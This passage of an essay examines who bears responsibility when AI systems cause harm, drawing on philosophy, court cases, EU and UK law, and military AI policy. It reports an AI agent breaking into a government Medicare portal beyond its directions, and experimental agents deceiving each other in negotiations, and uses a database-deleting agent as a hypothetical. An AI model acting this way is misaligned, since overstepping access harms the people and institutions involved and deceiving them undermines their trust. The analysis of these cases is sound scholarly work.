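The second premise is the easiest to attack. Makers can often foresee that a system will make mistakes, even if they can't foresee which ones. Suppose tests show that the chest-pain system wrongly sends home 3 patients in every 1,000. A hospital that sees 10,000 such patients a year should expect about 30 wrongful discharges, although it can't say who the patients will be. The hospital's managers accept that risk when they install the system, so we can ask them whether it was worth taking and what they did to reduce it.

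In the ambulance case, this leads to an ordinary human failure. The designers could have tested the system on records from a hospital where patients come by car, and a few hundred records might have exposed the rule it had learned. If they skipped the test to save money, they deserve blame because they controlled that decision and could have foreseen its dangers, whether or not they could have predicted this man's death.

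The reply works less well when everyone has been careful. Suppose doctors wrongly discharge 5 patients in 1,000 and the system wrongly discharges 3. Suppose also that the designers tested the system thoroughly and the hospital told its patients about the remaining risk. Installing the system was then the right decision. But some of the doctors' mistakes came from carelessness, so those patients' families had someone to blame, while the families of patients the system wrongly discharges have nobody to blame.

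A critic of the responsibility gap can answer that a safer hospital should look like this, with some wrongs replaced by a smaller number of misfortunes, much like deaths after well-performed surgery. That answer seems right for the discharges, which resemble accidents. It is less satisfying for Sparrow's weapon, because "misfortune" is an odd word for an attack on surrendering soldiers whom the weapon selected as its target.

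Responsibility is also hard to assign when many people each contributed a little. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility?*, list eight candidates for responsibility when a machine-learning system does harm, and all but the organisation and the system itself have an excuse. The algorithm developers built a general-purpose tool. The software engineers could not foresee how it would behave after learning, and the data scientists made no decisions about individuals. Many of the people who supplied the training data didn't know they had done so. The managers neither understood the system nor decided individual cases, and the users had to work with something they did not understand.

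Some of these excuses are better than others. A manager who buys a system she does not understand could have asked someone who did, but a patient whose old record ended up in the training data had no such chance. Still, we can know that six people each took a small part of a risk without knowing how to divide the blame among them.

### Several gaps, or none

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the debate has run separate problems together. They distinguish four gaps:

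- Culpability: nobody is a fair target of blame for the harm.
- Moral accountability: the people involved cannot explain what happened or their own part in it, because they do not understand the system well enough.
- Public accountability: citizens cannot get an explanation from the institutions that use the system to make decisions about them.
- Active responsibility: the people who design, run or use the system do not recognise their duties to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry them out.

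The rural hospital could have all four gaps at once, and each would need a different remedy. If its doctors can't say why the system sent the man home, better tools for inspecting the system would help. If his family can't get an explanation from the hospital, they need a right to one and an official who must provide it. For the last gap, the hospital could make a named engineer responsible for testing the system before each new site starts using it.

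None of these steps makes anyone culpable for a death that has already happened. But if the engineer neglects her duty and another patient dies, her failure will be easy to identify. Closing the gap in active responsibility can therefore prevent a later gap in culpability. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci trace the gaps to organisations and laws as well as technology, and even a system that does not learn can cause them, as when a hospital loses track of who was responsible for an ordinary spreadsheet.

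Daniel Tigard rejects the idea of a responsibility gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He thinks people who see a gap take too narrow a view of what it means to hold someone responsible. Besides blaming and punishing, people ask one another for reasons, demand changes and expect repairs, and they adapt these practices to new circumstances. The dead man's family can insist that the hospital explain itself and that the designers correct the system, even if nobody acted from a bad motive.

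Tigard shows that there will nearly always be somebody from whom the family can fairly demand an explanation or repair. Matthias's argument was about the narrower question of whether anyone deserves blame, which such demands don't settle. A mother whose child broke a neighbour's window should apologise and pay for the glass even if she supervised him properly and so isn't at fault. Much of the disagreement between Tigard and Matthias is therefore about whether it is enough for someone to answer for the damage in this way, as most people would accept it is for a broken window.

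### Accountable machines

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders challenged the assumption that only people can be moral agents. They argued that a program can be accountable for an action without being responsible for it. An agent is accountable, in their sense, if it is the source of a morally good or bad action. It is responsible only if it also has the mental states that make praise and blame appropriate.

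Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" in a sense closer to how people deal with a dog that bites than to the usual sense of having to explain oneself. The dog's owner may muzzle it, retrain it or keep it away from children without supposing that it knew better. For programs, they suggested monitoring and modification, disconnection from other systems and, in extreme cases, deletion without a backup. They thought people could then describe a harm as a moral wrong, or act against its source, without first having to find a guilty human behind it.

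The obvious worry is that humans will be held less responsible than they should be. Fritz and colleagues criticise Floridi's approach, along with two others, for extending the idea of moral agency to the behaviour of computers. They would reserve the words "agent" and "agency" for people and describe what computers contribute in other terms. They believe this is the only way to do justice to both human responsibility and the moral importance of what computers do.

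In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) explain that when a company calls a failure "autonomous behaviour", it seems to have explained the failure without identifying anyone responsible. Suppose an AI agent deletes a company's database. Someone gave the agent permission to delete data, someone designed its training, and someone approved its use, but the word "autonomous" draws attention away from all of them. Medsker and Virmani add that such systems act faster than people can intervene, which makes people's earlier decisions more important.

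They go too far in claiming that a system's apparent decisions always reflect objectives and constraints that people originally chose. People chose the reward, the training data and the hospital, and they should answer for those choices, but nobody chose the ambulance rule, which came from a coincidence in the records.

Floridi and Sanders can also point out that blame isn't a fixed quantity. Correcting a program doesn't excuse the company that released it, just as muzzling a dog doesn't excuse the owner who let it off the lead. The objection is better understood as a prediction that people who call a machine an agent will ask less of its makers. This is a psychological claim that experiments can test. Meanwhile, courts have found ways to deal with acts that nobody in particular intended.

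### How the law attributes an act without a guilty mind

Most legal systems treat intention as important, which seems to make it hard to apply the law to machines that may have none. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that courts have never treated intention simply as a fact about what went on in someone's head. In a well-known American case, a man named Zehmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later claimed he had been joking. The court enforced the agreement because his words and conduct had reasonably led the buyer to think he was serious.

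The law goes further with organisations. A corporation has no mind, but courts convict corporations by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company or by combining what several employees knew. In civil cases, an employer is liable for harm that an employee wrongfully causes in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. American statutes also bind a business to contracts made by its software, even when no human reviewed the deal, because the business chose to use the software that way.

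Gervais and Nay want courts to treat AI systems in a similar way. A system's conduct would count as the conduct of the people and companies behind it, without the system becoming a legal person with rights or debts. In their words, "The AI is the means of attribution, not its target." They think this rules out a familiar excuse. If the law gave a system's behaviour no legal meaning, each person involved could point to its autonomy and deny any part in the result.

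They propose five factors for deciding when a court should treat a system's conduct as intentional:

- Autonomy and initiative: how far the system's behaviour went beyond what a person told it to do.
- Goal persistence: whether it kept pursuing an objective when it met obstacles.
- Inducement of reliance: whether its makers designed it to win trust or emotional attachment.
- Opacity: whether anyone, including its designers, can explain or reconstruct what it did.
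- Deployment context: whether it worked in a high-risk field such as health care, or with vulnerable people.

To support the first two factors, Gervais and Nay report two experiments. In the first, an AI agent had to build a small web server while the environment kept creating problems, such as missing software and corrupted files. In 50 trials the agent never swapped its goal for an easier one. It changed methods instead of repeating failed commands, and it succeeded most often when all four kinds of problem occurred together, because it then abandoned its original approach altogether. In the second experiment, pairs of agents regularly misled each other in 100 negotiations over a software licence, for example by claiming budget limits that were not in their instructions.

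An AI coding program designed and ran much of this research, and did the first evaluation of the results, with little human guidance, so the findings need independent confirmation. They are useful mainly as evidence of what companies should expect. Under the American Model Penal Code, a person is reckless if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Gervais and Nay argue that as evidence of persistent, inventive behaviour accumulates, companies that release agents into high-risk settings without safeguards will find it harder to deny knowing of such a risk. Deliberately avoiding tests that would reveal the risk may also count as knowledge.

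At the rural hospital, a manager who knew that nobody had tested the system on patients arriving by car, understood the danger, and installed it anyway could be reckless. If she never thought about the danger but should have, she was negligent, which is a lesser fault. In both cases the court examines her decision to install the system, so it doesn't need a theory of what the system intended.

The five factors are a strange test of intention, however, because only the first two concern whether the system acted with a purpose. Opacity is a lack of evidence about how the system acted. That may be a good reason to make the company explain what happened, or to draw an inference against the company if it can't, but a system does not act more purposefully because nobody understands it. The last factor concerns who might get hurt. Gervais and Nay could accept all this, since they regard legal intention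 as a tool for assigning responsibility and expect the same conduct to count as intentional in one area of law but not in another. But then the dead man's family would learn very little from a court's finding of intention about who deserved blame.

They recognise this limit in criminal law. Punishment requires someone we can meaningfully blame, so they reject convicting the machine and would use criminal law only as a last resort, after civil liability and regulation. Attribution can therefore close much of the gap in compensation, but it leaves Danaher's retribution gap open wherever no human was reckless or worse.

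Courts and legislatures have taken some steps in this direction, although the law firm Jones Walker stresses in a commentary on Mondaq that the five factors are not an established legal test. A California law bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil case by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation or foreseeability, so they are not automatically liable. In Canada, a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot on its website was a separate entity responsible for its own statements. A Florida court let several claims proceed over the death of a 14-year-old who had used a Character.AI chatbot, based on allegations about the product's design and foreseeable harm. The court did not need to decide whether the chatbot was conscious, and it has not ruled on whether the claims are true.

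### Whom people actually blame

Danaher's argument depends on what people feel when a machine does harm, and so does the worry that talk of machine agents lets companies escape blame. A study could test both by showing two groups of people the same biased hiring decision, and telling one group that a manager made it and the other that a language model did. The decision needs to be the same because machines and people often do different kinds of harm in real cases, which makes it hard to tell whether people assign blame differently because of the harm or because of who caused it.

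The experiment would also have to measure how people judge everyone else involved. If participants blamed the language model less than the manager, they might feel that the rejected applicant had been wronged less, or they might have shifted the blame to the employer that used the model. The first result would count against a retribution gap, since people would have less desire to punish anyone. The second would suggest that people can find a human to blame with little philosophical guidance.

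In the research described in Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants read about real cases, such as software that added racist labels to photographs, and said how much they blamed the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. In some versions the AI had a name, an age, a height and a hobby. Participants tended to blame the AI more when they thought its mind was more like a human's.

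Companies choose the names and personalities of their products, so they may be able to influence who gets the blame. It is harder to establish whether the company benefits, because the answer partly depends on how researchers measure blame. If participants divide 100 points of blame among the parties, every point they give the AI comes from someone else. If they rate each party separately, they can blame the AI more without blaming the company less. Only separate ratings can test the claim that blaming a machine makes people ask less of its makers.

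People seem to judge machines severely even when the machines don't have human-like names. In studies of traffic accidents, they have tended to rate a machine driver's action as worse than the same action by a human driver. This is awkward for Matthias's argument but doesn't refute it, because his third premise is about whom people should blame. If that premise is true, many people are angry at something that cannot deserve their anger, and the machine has become the scapegoat Danaher feared.

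### An agent on a government website

A case from 2026 shows how these ideas apply when the harm is fairly small. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an internal OpenAI agent was researching Australian medical spending on 19 June, Australian time. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

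OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed the responsible agency's address for security tips from the public, and staff noticed the message the next day. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and apologised. In his opening statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), he said the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to". He said this should not have happened and that the company should have handled its response better.

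Kwon apologised for two things, and only one of them raises a question about machines. The other, the late warning, was a familiar human failure. People at OpenAI knew about the incident for at least four weeks before they told the agency, and they could have foreseen that the government would want to know. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, was deeply disappointed by the delay. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Kwon as explaining that staff had seen the incident as a technical matter and contacted their technical counterparts. He accepted that this was not good enough. Ordinary standards of care apply to what the staff did, so the delay leaves no responsibility gap.

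The break-in itself is a better candidate. Kwon called it accidental, and on his account nobody had directed the agent to do it. On Matthias's argument, the staff neither controlled nor foresaw the act, and the agent is not a fit target for blame. On the reply about risk, the company answers for running an agent with internet access and without its usual safeguards. How much blame follows depends on what its staff could have expected in June. They could not have learned from the attack by OpenAI's agents on the technology firm Hugging Face, which happened in July. But Gervais and Nay had published their experiments about three weeks before the break-in, and an agent that turns to a second agency after failing at the first fits the persistence they described. That is some evidence that such behaviour was foreseeable in general. It doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew of a substantial risk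 to government websites and ignored it, as recklessness would require.

Gervais and Nay's theory of attribution requires less. The agent chose its own means and kept going after an obstacle, so it scores highly on the first two factors, while reliance hardly matters because nobody outside the company was dealing with it. A court that followed their theory could treat the break-in as OpenAI's act even if no employee wanted it. In his apology, Kwon similarly took responsibility on the company's behalf for what he described as an accident, much as the mother pays for the window.

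In Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's terms, the hearing helped with public accountability because elected representatives could question a senior executive, though OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. The company's new precautions address active responsibility. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this had allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. Neither the hearing nor the precautions identified anyone who deserved blame for the break-in. But no patient is known to have been injured, so few people had a strong reason to want someone punished, and the case is a poor test of Danaher's retribution gap.

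In November the Australian government accepted all the recommendations of a review into the incident, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. It plans to make AI companies report such incidents, to set up a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and to consider changes to criminal law. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* adds that officials will consider an offence of failing to prevent harm, for companies that seriously neglect their regulatory duties. OpenAI is not expected to face penalties for the break-in, which Albanese described as minor.

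An offence of that kind would be closer to the reply about risk than to any theory of machine agency. Prosecutors could focus on the precautions a company failed to take, without having to prove that anyone there intended what its agent did. Companies that report incidents promptly are expected to receive some protection from penalties, which gives them a reason to avoid a delay like the four-week one for which OpenAI had to apologise.

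## Why people are said to have to take the final decision

A company that took good precautions could meet the duties Australia plans to impose and still let its agents act alone. Many institutions go further and want a person to take the final decision. A doctor could then still admit the man with chest pain after the system had recommended sending him home.

### The Ethics Council and the Vatican

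The German Ethics Council, an independent body that advises Germany's parliament and government, wants to stop responsibility from spreading so thinly that nobody holds it. Its *Humans and Machines* (2023) recommends that "at the end of any technical process" there should be a person with the power to decide, who is able and obliged to take responsibility for the decision. Armin Grunwald, a philosopher of technology who helped draft the Opinion, insists in the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's *KIT Expert on Current Topic of Artificial Intelligence* that people keep "the final word".

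The Council defines action narrowly, as purposive, intentional and controlled activity. A doctor acts when she signs a discharge letter, for example, but not when she sneezes. The Council assumes that machines have no intentions of their own, so by this definition they don't act, however much they change the world. They therefore can't be responsible for what they bring about, and responsibility falls on the people behind them.

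It describes responsibility as a relation with five parts: who is responsible, to whom, before what authority, for what, and under what norm. In the emergency department, the doctor is responsible to the patient, before a court or medical board, for the discharge, under the standards of emergency care. If the system discharges the patient on its own, the other four parts remain, but nobody takes the doctor's place as the one responsible.

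The Council accepts that a machine could bear responsibility if it were able to change its surroundings in an active, purposeful and controlled way, and that it would then have to count as a person. It thinks treating machines as persons would be inappropriate now or in the foreseeable future. Its demand that people take the final decision therefore depends on a judgement about what machines are like, and philosophers such as List would dispute that judgement even for some current systems.

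Two of its recommendations on medicine can conflict. The first is that hospitals must offer an AI application to all relevant patients where careful studies show that it is better than conventional treatment. The second is that even severe staff shortages can't justify fully replacing doctors, which would endanger patients' well-being because in complex cases they need a "personal counterpart" who is responsible for their treatment. A hospital can follow both as long as the system advises and the doctor decides well, but it can't fully follow both if patients do best when nobody overrules the system.

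Grunwald's slogan also goes further than his considered view. He thinks that even complete delegation of decisions to AI can serve human autonomy. He rules out machines deciding people's fates by their manufacturers' rules "without expert human control". But people can have control without taking every final decision. A hospital that checks the system's results every month and can withdraw it has control, even if no doctor approves individual discharges.

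Pope Leo XIV has addressed the subject from a religious standpoint in an encyclical. The Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) describes its theme as safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. Leo signed the letter on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his letter on the treatment of workers in the industrial age. The date suggests that he sees AI as a question about economic power as well as technology.

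*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025, holds that God created human beings in his image, that intelligence belongs to a whole embodied person, and that only a human is a moral agent who exercises freedom and accepts the consequences. It concludes that people must make the decisions about a patient's treatment. Pope Francis had drawn a similar conclusion about war in 2024, when he told G7 leaders that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

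According to this theology, the doctor's dignity comes from God, so it doesn't shrink if neuroscientists show that reward learning shaped her choice. But the argument can't persuade hospital staff and patients who don't share the belief. The patient's dignity also doesn't settle who should decide about him. That depends on whether only humans are moral agents, a claim the Ethics Council tries to defend without theology.

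### What the law requires

European law restricts automated decisions but does not generally require a human to make the final decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or has the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person must be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

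Under the exceptions, a machine may decide, and a human has to step in only if the affected person asks. The rules are stricter for health data, where an automated decision requires explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Article 22 would allow the chest-pain system to discharge a patient by itself if he had explicitly agreed and could ask for a doctor to reconsider.

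It is often unclear whether a machine or a person made a decision. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case, concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA scores people on how likely they are to repay. It gave the woman her score but, citing trade secrecy, wouldn't reveal how it weighted the factors. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

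The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held that producing a score that plays such a determining role is itself an automated decision. Otherwise the agency could escape Article 22 because the bank made the final decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how the agency had calculated it. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. It left the German court to determine whether national law contained a valid exception, according to the CJEU's *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023).

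The ruling matters for any institution that puts a person at the end of an automated process. If an outside company sends the hospital a risk score for each patient, and doctors discharge nearly everyone below a certain score, then by the CJEU's reasoning the score might be the decision, even though a doctor signs every letter. A court might treat a system that the hospital ran itself differently, because the CJEU was partly worried that, with two companies involved, a person might get an explanation from neither.

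Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee their use effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of the tendency to trust machines too much, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes the triage of emergency patients, so it would probably cover the chest-pain system. But being able to reverse a decision is different from having to approve it. If a doctor watches a screen of discharges and can cancel any of them, the system may satisfy Article 14 even though the doctor makes no decision about most of the patients.

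The Act comes closest to requiring a human final decision when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can exempt police, migration and border authorities. None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

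Britain has loosened its rule on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, confirms in its *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) that most of the remaining data protection provisions took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British lender can now generally refuse a loan automatically if it informs the applicant and lets her make her case, contest the refusal and obtain human intervention.

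The loosening changes much less for hospitals, because under the new text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) in British law, significant decisions that use health data still need explicit consent, or a basis in contract or law together with a substantial public interest. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Ministers can make regulations about what is meaningful, so they could settle whether a doctor who glances at a recommendation for ten seconds has taken part in the decision.

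### The argument from human distinctiveness

The demand for a human final decision is often a demand that machines not do something that only humans are fit to do. One can set the argument out like this:

1. Only a being that can be responsible for a serious decision may take it.
2. To be responsible, a being must act for reasons that it can examine, and must be more than a product of its training.
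3. Humans meet this condition and machines do not.
4. Therefore only humans may take serious decisions.

"More than a product of its training" could mean that no process of reward learning produced the choice. If humans are reward learners too, the doctor fails this test along with the system, and neither may decide about the patient. But someone or something has to, because leaving him in the waiting room is also a decision and may kill him. Since the test rules out both the doctor and the system, it gives no reason to prefer the doctor.

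The phrase could instead mean that the being can examine what its training gave it and change as a result. The doctor may pass this test, since reward learning could be how her brain does the examining. But then a machine doesn't fail merely because it learned from reward, and someone has to show that the particular machine lacks this ability. There is a good case that today's models lack it, since frozen weights keep a model from revising its values. That case would no longer hold if engineers built systems that could revise their aims for good reasons, so it supports a rule only for present machines.

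The Ethics Council would deny that people are reward learners in any sense that threatens its view. Like Julian Nida-Rümelin, it holds that people are free because they can act for reasons. Its objection that behaviourists ignore the inner life doesn't apply to a reward learner that plans. Its better argument is that human reason depends on having a body and living among other people. A doctor knows what pain and fear are like, and this may help her notice that a patient is playing down his symptoms. If so, she should make better decisions about such patients, and researchers can test whether she does.

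Another problem remains even if humans are as special as the Council believes. A person can be responsible for a decision without giving it final approval. The Council itself says that people in different roles bear responsibility for automated systems. A hospital director who tests the system, installs it and monitors its results is responsible for how it discharges patients. Anyone who argues that a doctor must approve each discharge needs to explain why the director's responsibility is not enough.

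### Answerability, correction, consent and reasons

Some reasons for keeping people in charge don't require them to have any special power of choice. If a man dies after a hospital sends him home, his family may want to question someone who could have kept him there. A doctor who expects to be questioned has a reason to be careful, and criticism can change what she does next time. This is also true if she is a reinforcement learner, and perhaps especially then. Someone who agrees with Sripada that nobody deserves blame could still support holding doctors to account because of these effects.

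The need for someone to answer for a decision doesn't determine who that should be. A doctor with four minutes per patient and no way to check the system's reasoning is a poor choice, and an engineer or manager who can investigate the system and switch it off may be a better one. The Ethics Council is right to require that the person who answers for a decision be able to take responsibility for it, as well as obliged to. To encourage this in public offices, it suggests considering an unusual requirement that officials justify following a machine's recommendation rather than departing from it.

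People can also correct a system's mistakes. One doctor's bad habit affects her own patients, but if forty hospitals use a system that has learned to admit whoever comes by ambulance, all forty will make the same mistake. A doctor who judges by other signs may notice that a man who came by car is grey and sweating. To catch such mistakes, she only has to make different errors from the system. A second system trained on other records might also catch them. The argument therefore supports having an independent check, and supports using a human only where a human is the best check available.

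A check can come after a decision takes effect only if the mistake can still be undone. If a nurse telephones every discharged patient the next morning, she can bring some of them back, but she can't help those who died overnight.

Correcting errors assumes that everyone agrees on what an error is. The chest-pain system deducts 0.20 for using a bed, and that figure determines how much risk patients bear to keep beds free, though nobody asked the patients. A system can predict heart attacks very accurately and still have no authority to impose this trade-off, just as a brilliant surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses. Power over people requires their consent, or at least the consent of a public that can change the rules.

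If people must take the final decision because consent matters, patients and the public have a stronger claim to it than doctors. If a doctor privately thinks a bed is worth 0.40, her patients haven't agreed to that figure any more than to the designers' figure. The hospital could do more to secure consent by publishing the deduction and letting an accountable board change it than by having a doctor sign each discharge.

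A public rule cannot respond to what an individual patient says. Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, traces "responsibility" to Latin words for pledging something in return. On her account, being responsible means answering to the people one's actions affect and treating them as humans, not datapoints. She is writing about war, but the idea also applies to a patient who says he lives alone and has no telephone. He is owed an answer that takes this into account, from someone who could have been in his position and has to live under the same rules.

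Two reward learners can be equals in that sense. The doctor may be a patient herself next year, and in this patient's place she would want a reason she could accept. A printed explanation from the system doesn't give him this, and neither does a doctor who is allowed to read out the result but not change it. This argument therefore supports giving the doctor the power to change the decision after hearing him. That is close to the right to human intervention in the GDPR, and it doesn't obviously require her to approve discharges that patients are happy with. The hospital would have to make objecting easy, though, since a frightened patient may not know that he can object.

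### Objections to a general rule

In the earlier example of a hospital where the system makes fewer mistakes than the doctors, the doctors would wrongly discharge 50 of 10,000 patients and the system 30. If taking the final decision means that doctors go by their own judgement, then under the rule they would send home 20 more people who should have stayed.

A doctor who sees the system's advice might do better than either would alone, but that depends on which recommendations she overrules. Suppose she keeps in 10 of the 30 patients whom the system would have wrongly discharged, but sends home 15 whom it would have rightly admitted. Then 35 patients are wrongly discharged, five more than if the system had decided alone. Someone could still think that a human counterpart is worth five more wrongful discharges. But the patients bear that risk, and they are entitled to know the figure before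 anyone accepts the risk for them.

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to make them. An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and delivers a shock within seconds of detecting a deadly rhythm, often when the patient is already unconscious. If it had to wait for a cardiologist's approval, it would be useless. The patient and the cardiologist made their decisions earlier, when the patient agreed to the implant and the cardiologist set the heart rate at which it would act. Taken literally, the Council's demand for a person at the end of any technical process would forbid the device. The demand is much more plausible if it means that people should decide while they can still think.

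A patient may also want to delegate the decision. A man who has seen the figures might prefer the system to an exhausted doctor. If the hospital insists on the doctor for the patient's own good, it overrides his choice in the name of human autonomy. Supporters of the rule can fairly ask whether he had an alternative, since a man with chest pain has little real choice between the system and a six-hour wait. He should also be able to change his mind, and he can delegate only decisions that are his to make. An official who finds software convenient can't consent to it on behalf of the people whose benefits it will cut.

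These objections are strong enough to defeat a rule that covers every decision, but they are much weaker when a decision is irreversible, the affected person hasn't agreed to automation, and someone has time to think.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) uses the term "autonomous weapon" for one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after someone activates it. The person who activates it may not know exactly what it will strike or when. Nobody can reverse a killing, and the person killed has not consented to it and can't reply to any reasons given afterwards.

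People defend autonomous weapons with the same objections to requiring a human decision that are raised in medicine. Like the defibrillator, a ship's automatic gun has to act quickly, because it has only seconds to destroy an incoming missile. It also targets an object rather than a person. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that are designed to attack people or whose effects are too unpredictable, and restrict the rest. Under those rules, states would still be able to use the ship's gun, with restrictions.

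The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers, because they don't panic or take revenge and needn't shoot first to protect themselves. If he is right, insisting on a human decision could lead to more civilian deaths. Schwarz thinks debates about military AI focus too much on legal compliance, since not everything lawful is ethical. She sees responsibility in war as a relation between persons, so a weapon can't take part in it, however well it follows the rules.

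The way people already fight is a problem for her view. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates has no relation with the people it kills, and may not know that they exist. So requiring a human decision doesn't ensure that the human treats anyone as more than a datapoint.

A better argument is that soldiers can refuse to fire, which limits the power of whoever commands them. A ruler who wants soldiers to shoot demonstrators needs many people to cooperate, and some may not. With enough autonomous weapons, a small group could kill without anyone else's cooperation, and more accurate weapons would make this danger worse. Human soldiers are a check on power even if they are less accurate than machines and even if reward learning explains everything they do.

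American policy doesn't require a person to approve each attack. The Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In early 2026 the department, which the administration calls the Department of War, demanded that the AI company Anthropic allow the military to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged this in court.

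In a statement on 26 February, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI systems were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but allowed that such weapons might prove critical to national defence. The company did not argue that only humans may decide to kill, so its objection, unlike Pope Francis's, would lapse if the systems became reliable and had proper oversight.

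The department said that it did not want weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides disputed who should guarantee that involvement. Officials argued that a supplier should not dictate how the military uses a lawful tool, and they had a point about consent, because Americans elected their government and not Anthropic. But voters have little control over a limit as vague as "appropriate levels". If they want a person to decide before a machine kills, a law requiring this would give them a firmer guarantee than a company's contract or a department's directive.

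The table shows how three possibilities would affect each reason for requiring a human to take the final decision: that humans are reinforcement learners, that machines decide more accurately than people, and that machines become able to bear responsibility.

| Ground | If humans are RL agents | If machines decide better | If machines become responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only humans are fit to decide | Fails, unless it rests on some other difference | Survives, but at a cost in lives | Fails |
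| Someone must be answerable | Survives; people still respond to criticism | Survives, but the person who installed the system could answer for it | Weaker; a machine might answer for itself |
| Errors must be correctable | Survives; the checker only has to make different errors | Survives only where people correct more errors than they add | Survives; responsible beings make mistakes too |
| Power needs consent | Survives | Survives; accuracy gives no authority over others | Survives; a responsible machine would need consent too |
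| The affected person is owed reasons by an equal | Survives; equals need the same standing, not a special kind of brain | Survives, mainly as a right to have a person reconsider | Depends on whether people and machines would live under the same rules and risks |

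## What happens when a person has the final say

A doctor who must approve every discharge may still decide very little. Suppose the chest-pain system recommends discharging a man, and the doctor's screen shows two buttons, one to discharge him and one to admit him. It might be better to keep him in the emergency department for three hours and repeat the blood test, but the screen doesn't offer that option, so she has to think of it herself.

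The system has already drafted the discharge letter, and she can send it with one click. To admit him, she must cancel the letter, find a bed and telephone the ward. Other patients are waiting, and if she has an average of 90 seconds for each and a proper check takes six minutes, she can check at most one in four and must accept the system's recommendation for the rest without checking it. Finally, the hospital requires doctors to write a justification, which a manager reads, when they depart from the recommendation, but not when they follow it.

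Something similar may happen to caseworkers who use Avola, a decision-support tool listed in a public register of algorithms. According to the register, caseworkers have the final say. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a participant pointed out that the register can't show the conditions in which they decide. They may be short of time, and may have to justify any disagreement with the tool in a report to quality-assurance staff. The German Ethics Council suggested the reverse, that officials justify following a machine. No one forbids the doctor or the caseworker to disagree, but the screen, the default, time pressure and paperwork all make agreeing easier.

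### When overruling helps

Suppose the system is right in 90 of 100 cases and the doctor overrules it in 15. She corrects 6 of its 10 errors but also overturns 9 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87% (90 + 6 − 9).

With only two options, overruling improves accuracy only when more than half of the overrules are correct, so she needed at least 8 of her 15 to be correct. If there are three or more options, she has to choose the right answer as well as reject a wrong one.

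The rule becomes harder to meet as systems improve. The doctor overruled 6 of 10 wrong answers (60%) and 9 of 90 right ones (10%), so she was six times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. That shows skill, but right answers outnumbered wrong ones by nine to one, so she had to be more than nine times as likely for her decisions to help overall. For a system with accuracy p, this ratio must exceed p/(1 − p). At 99% accuracy it must exceed 99, so a doctor with the same skill would do more damage.

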